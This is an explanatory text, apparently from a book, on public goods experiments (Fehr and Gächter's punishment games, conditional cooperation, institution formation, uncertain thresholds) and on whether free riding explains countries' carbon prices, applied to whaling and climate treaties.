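In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, the economists Fehr and Gächter (2000) put players in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens a round to keep or put in a shared pot. Players exchanged their tokens for cash at the end. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including those who had given nothing. A player who gave a token therefore lost 0.6, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

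| Players who give everything | Each of them gets | Each player who gives nothing gets | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

This game is a smaller version of the ten-state example. A player earns 12 more tokens by giving nothing, whatever the others do. Givers still earn more than they would if nobody gave when three of the four players give, but not when only two do.

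In theory, if all the players were selfish and knew it, nobody would ever give anything. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve earlier experiments in which players typically gave 40% to 60% of their money in the first rounds. But by the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing, and many of the rest gave almost nothing.

### People who give if others give

One explanation for the decline is that many people give only as long as others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) tested this in *Are people conditionally cooperative* with 44 students in Zurich. The students played the same four-person game only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

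Each student wrote down how much they would give for every possible average gift by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. They also chose a single fixed gift without knowing what the others would do. A die roll then picked one player in each group. That player gave the amount their schedule listed for the others' average gift, and the other three gave the fixed amounts they had chosen. Any entry in a schedule could therefore cost the student who wrote it real money.

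Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing whatever the others did. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The last three followed no clear pattern.

Only four of the 44 participants always matched the others' average contribution exactly. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than that average, and they offered more than it in only about 12% of their answers.

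Suppose each conditional cooperator gives 10 tokens in the first round, then in each later round gives the average of what the other players gave in the previous one. A free rider always gives nothing. The table shows what each cooperator gives over ten rounds.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cooperators, one free rider | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
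| Two cooperators, two free riders | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Nine cooperators, one free rider | 10 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Four cooperators who give 90% of the others' average | 10 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |

One free rider is enough to ruin cooperation in a group of four, even though the other three would have kept giving 10 tokens indefinitely without them. A larger group keeps cooperating for longer when it has a single free rider. The group in the last row has no free rider, but its members still end up giving less than half of what they gave at first, because each tries to give slightly less than the others. Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively proposed that this downward spiral explains why contributions decline in almost all public goods experiments.

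If 30% of people are free riders, a random group of four includes at least one about three times out of four, and a random group of ten almost always does. Contributions in real groups fall more slowly than those in the first row of the table. The fixed groups that Fehr and Gächter studied still gave 3.2 tokens each in the tenth round.

In these games, cooperators can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts the other cooperators. The grim trigger had the same problem. To keep its partners, a state needs a way to penalize only the defector.

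### Paying to punish

After each round, Fehr and Gächter let players see what each of the others had given and spend tokens to reduce anyone's earnings. One penalty point cost the punisher 1 token and took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. Further points cost progressively more, and ten points cost 30 tokens in total.

A lone free rider among three full givers earns 44 tokens, 12 more than each player earns when all four give fully. If each of the other three spends 1 token on punishment, the free rider loses 13.2 tokens and would have earned more by giving. But a selfish player would rather let someone else spend the token. In the last round, or in a group that will never meet again, punishing brings the punisher no gain. Standard theory therefore predicts that the option to punish will make no difference.

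Of the 112 students in the experiment, 72 played in groups that the computer reshuffled every round, and 40 stayed in the same group throughout. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some in one order and some in the other.

| Groups | Punishment possible | Average gift over ten rounds | Average gift in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Reshuffled | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
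| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of the players gave all 20 tokens in the last round when they could punish each other, while 53% of the same people gave nothing when they could not. Contributions changed as soon as punishment was introduced or removed. The reshuffled groups also kept contributing when they could punish, although a player had almost no chance of meeting the same three people again in the next round.

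Players who gave far less than the others were heavily punished. In the fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 penalty points on average, which cost about two-thirds of that round's earnings. Most players who were punished then gave more, and in the fixed groups 89% of them raised their contribution in the next round, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

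In the working-paper version, Fehr and Gächter (1999) attributed the punishment to anger. They found that free riding caused strong negative emotions among cooperators, which were stronger the further a free rider fell below the group's standard. Anger makes the threat of punishment credible because an angry person will punish even at a loss.

But punishment destroys the target's tokens and uses up the punisher's, so groups at first earned less with the option to punish than without it. Fixed groups earned more with it from the fourth round on, and about 20% more by the last round. Reshuffled groups earned more with it only in the last two rounds.

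### When the punished can hit back

Punished players in these experiments had no good way to retaliate, because they did not know who had punished them and the screen listed the other players' gifts without names and in random order. Some players still punished generous givers. Fehr and Gächter thought some of these punishers were free riders taking revenge on cooperators in general.

The economist Nikos Nikiforakis repeated the experiment but also let players punish those who had punished them. Contributions then fell steadily towards zero in both fixed and reshuffled groups, about as fast as when nobody could punish. A likely reason is that players had much more to lose by punishing a free rider who could strike back.

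The results also depend on where the players live. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran public goods games with sixteen comparable groups around the world. In some places, people punished only those who gave little. In others, they punished high contributors as much as low contributors, and in some of these, punishment did not raise cooperation.

The whaling dispute is closer to Nikiforakis's version. Japan, Norway and Iceland always knew that the United States was threatening them, and each could threaten to retaliate, for example over a vote on Alaska's bowhead hunt or the future of an American base. Punishing was also relatively more expensive. A Zurich student could spend one token to take 4.4 from a successful free rider, whereas an import ban would have cost American buyers and exporters money too.

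### Voting for a binding rule

States that join a treaty usually commit themselves in advance. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) let players set up an institution that would punish free riding on their behalf. Each player first decided whether to take part, and those who did then voted on whether to create the institution, which would bind only them.

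The payoffs in the four-person game above show what coalition theory predicts. Suppose the institution makes each of its members give all 20 tokens. Three members would get 24 each, instead of the 20 they would get without an institution, while the outsider would get 44. If one of the three left, the other two would get only 16 each by continuing, so they would stop. If the outsider joined, he or she would get 32 instead of 44. Three is therefore the stable size, as four was in the ten-state example.

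Players did not behave this way. Many who were willing to join refused to bind themselves while someone else stayed out and profited. Most of the institutions that succeeded included everyone. In effect, the players imposed their own minimum participation rule of four out of four. The threat to abandon the scheme made staying out costly, because an outsider could expect 20 tokens instead of 44.

This refusal can leave a group better or worse off than the theory predicts. If it brings in the fourth player, everyone gets 32. If it doesn't, everyone gets 20, and three players have turned down 24 because they did not want the fourth to get 44. Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that people can create such institutions, but they follow principles that standard theory leaves out.

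The result did not hold in larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) compared groups of four, eight and twelve, and found that the larger groups almost never formed an institution. Part of the reason may be that a larger group has more people who could decline to join. If each person is 90% likely to join, a group of four has a 66% chance of including everyone, a group of eight 43% and a group of twelve 28%. That drop is too small to explain why the larger groups almost never succeeded, so their members may also have been less willing to join, or less confident that everyone else would.

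This suggests that a sense of fairness is unlikely to hold together a treaty of 89 members. The moratorium has lasted with a few states outside it, but most of its supporters, unlike the students in the experiments, give up nothing by keeping the rule.

### A danger point that everyone can see

Some shared resources collapse once they fall below a threshold. Suppose that in the ten-state example the whale stock collapses if fewer than eight states hold back, and that each state then loses a further 10 units.

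If seven other states are holding back, the eighth gets 4.5 by joining them and −3 by defecting, since it gains 7 from their restraint but loses 10. It therefore holds back without an outside enforcer. A ninth state would still free ride, since it gets 8 by defecting and 5.5 by holding back. If no other state is holding back, a single state can't prevent the collapse, so it defects too. The known threshold turns most of the dilemma into a coordination game with a good outcome and a bad one.

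Now suppose that nobody knows where the threshold is, and that it is equally likely to be any number of states from one to ten. Each additional state that holds back lowers the chance of collapse by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1 unit to that state. With the ordinary benefit of 1 unit, it gains 2 units but gives up 3.5, so it defects again, even though its restraint would be worth 20 units to the whole group. Holding back would be worthwhile for a state only if each state stood to lose at least 25 units in a collapse.

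Cooperation depends heavily on how uncertain the threshold is. If states know that it is seven, eight or nine cooperating states, each additional state from the seventh to the ninth lowers the chance of collapse by about 33 percentage points. A state that joins then gains 3.3 units from the lower risk plus the usual 1, which is more than joining costs it. An agreement among nine states can therefore hold, because any state that left would lose more than it saved.

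In 2012 Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg ran an experiment in which groups of ten players stood to lose real money if their contributions fell short of a threshold. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew what it was, but cooperation broke down and the groups fell short when they knew only a wide range in which it lay. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

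Whalers were in the second situation in the 1950s. The commission's scientists could say that the Antarctic stocks were declining, but not how small they could get before collapsing. Better surveys would have helped, though perhaps less than the experiment suggests, because a whale stock usually shrinks gradually without passing a sharp limit. An impatient whaler also might not have minded a collapse that came after he had sold his ships.

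### From students to governments

The players in Zurich could not leave the game, hide their contributions or find out who had punished them. Governments can leave most treaties, Soviet whalers hid their catches for decades, and everyone knows which country has imposed a sanction. These differences make cooperation harder for governments than for the players.

Other differences make cooperation easier for diplomats than for players in the lab. Fehr and Gächter's players were anonymous, could not talk and knew which round was the last. Diplomats meet year after year with no known final round, and they can offer one another trade deals or votes on other matters. Every experiment also leaves out some of the domestic pressures on governments. A minister who funds a whaling fleet may care more about a few fishing towns than about the country's total payoff.

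Unlike states, the players also all benefited equally from cooperation. Each gained 0.4 tokens from every token in the pot, so a person who gave nothing was plainly taking advantage of the others. A government that sees whales only as food gains little from other countries' restraint, so punishing it may look less like justice to onlookers and more like bullying. Iceland responded to American pressure much more angrily than one would expect from the students' questionnaires.

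It seems safest to rely on the direction of these results, not their size. People withdraw cooperation when others free ride, they will pay something to punish, and retaliation weakens punishment. Because officials and voters are people, these habits probably influence how governments behave. But the 18-token average in a group of four does not predict what 89 states will do, and the collapse of institutions at eight players is a reason to doubt even the direction of the most encouraging findings.

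### Do large countries hold back more?

Economists can also look for free riding in what governments do. In *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) pointed out that weak climate policies do not prove free riding, because governments might also give in to industry lobbies or lack public support. They therefore looked for a pattern that only free riding would produce.

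Suppose each person in country *i* cuts emissions by *a*, at a cost of *c*(*a*), and everyone in the world gets a benefit *b*(*A*) from the total cut *A*. If the country has *P* people and each of them cuts one more unit, the total rises by *P* units. A government that cares only about its own citizens therefore keeps asking for larger cuts until the extra cost to each person equals *P* times the extra benefit to each person. It can bring this about with a carbon price:

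price = *P* × *b*′(*A*)

Here *b*′(*A*) is what one more unit of cuts is worth to one person. It is the same everywhere, so the price should be proportional to the country's population. Nearly all the benefit of a small country's cuts goes to other countries, while a large country keeps more of it. A government that cared about the whole world would use the world's population instead.

The prediction that large countries will have the highest carbon prices also holds if countries can form a treaty. In Schmidt and colleagues' version, a country joins only if the other members together have no more than twice its population. At most two countries of unequal size then join, and the largest is always one of them.

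In 2020 the average price on carbon emissions was $0.73 a tonne in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67.40 in Sweden. The model instead predicts an American price about 33 times the Swedish one, because the United States has about 33 times as many people.

Schmidt and colleagues then compared carbon prices and populations in 195 countries, counting the price as zero in countries without one. They found no significant relationship. Each extra percentage point of the world's population went with a price 22 cents lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaving out China and India or looking only at Europe did not change this.

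They also analysed the 40 countries that had a carbon price, allowing for income, emissions per person, quality of government, dependence on fossil fuels, the size of industry, air pollution and expected climate damage. Population still had no significant effect in any version of the analysis. They concluded that the data do not support the free-rider hypothesis and that other obstacles, such as fear of losing business to foreign competitors, may matter more.

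The test is clever, but it has weaknesses. Members of the European Union set part of their carbon price together through a common emissions market, so the price in a small member state partly reflects a decision by a bloc of about 450 million people. Carbon prices also leave out subsidies for clean energy and rules on cars and power stations, which some large countries prefer to carbon pricing. Forty countries in a single year is also a small sample for ruling out an effect.

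If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, spread evenly over everyone, Sweden's share is about 26 cents, so its government charges more than two hundred times what narrow self-interest would justify. The American share is about $8.50, more than ten times the actual price. Free riding explains why the United States would charge $8.50 instead of $200, but not why the price was below a dollar, which must have more to do with domestic politics.

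People who work on climate policy seem to agree that free riding is not the main obstacle. Schmidt and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of experts from the UN climate convention and the UN's scientific panel on climate change, who on the whole rated opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle. Most of the other obstacles got high ratings from more of the experts than free riding did. In another survey, by three of the same economists, experts on carbon pricing recommended a higher price for their own country acting alone than for the whole world acting together, if the country could also charge for the carbon in its imports. A free rider would do the opposite, but a government that cares about everyone might well set a higher price to make up for cuts that other countries fail to make.

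The choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right. If governments are free riding, Nordhaus's tariff on countries outside a climate club addresses the problem directly. If they mainly fear for their own industries, Schmidt and colleagues think a charge on the carbon in imports may work better. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's simulations favoured the tariff, but they assumed that governments are self-interested in a way that these carbon prices give reason to doubt.
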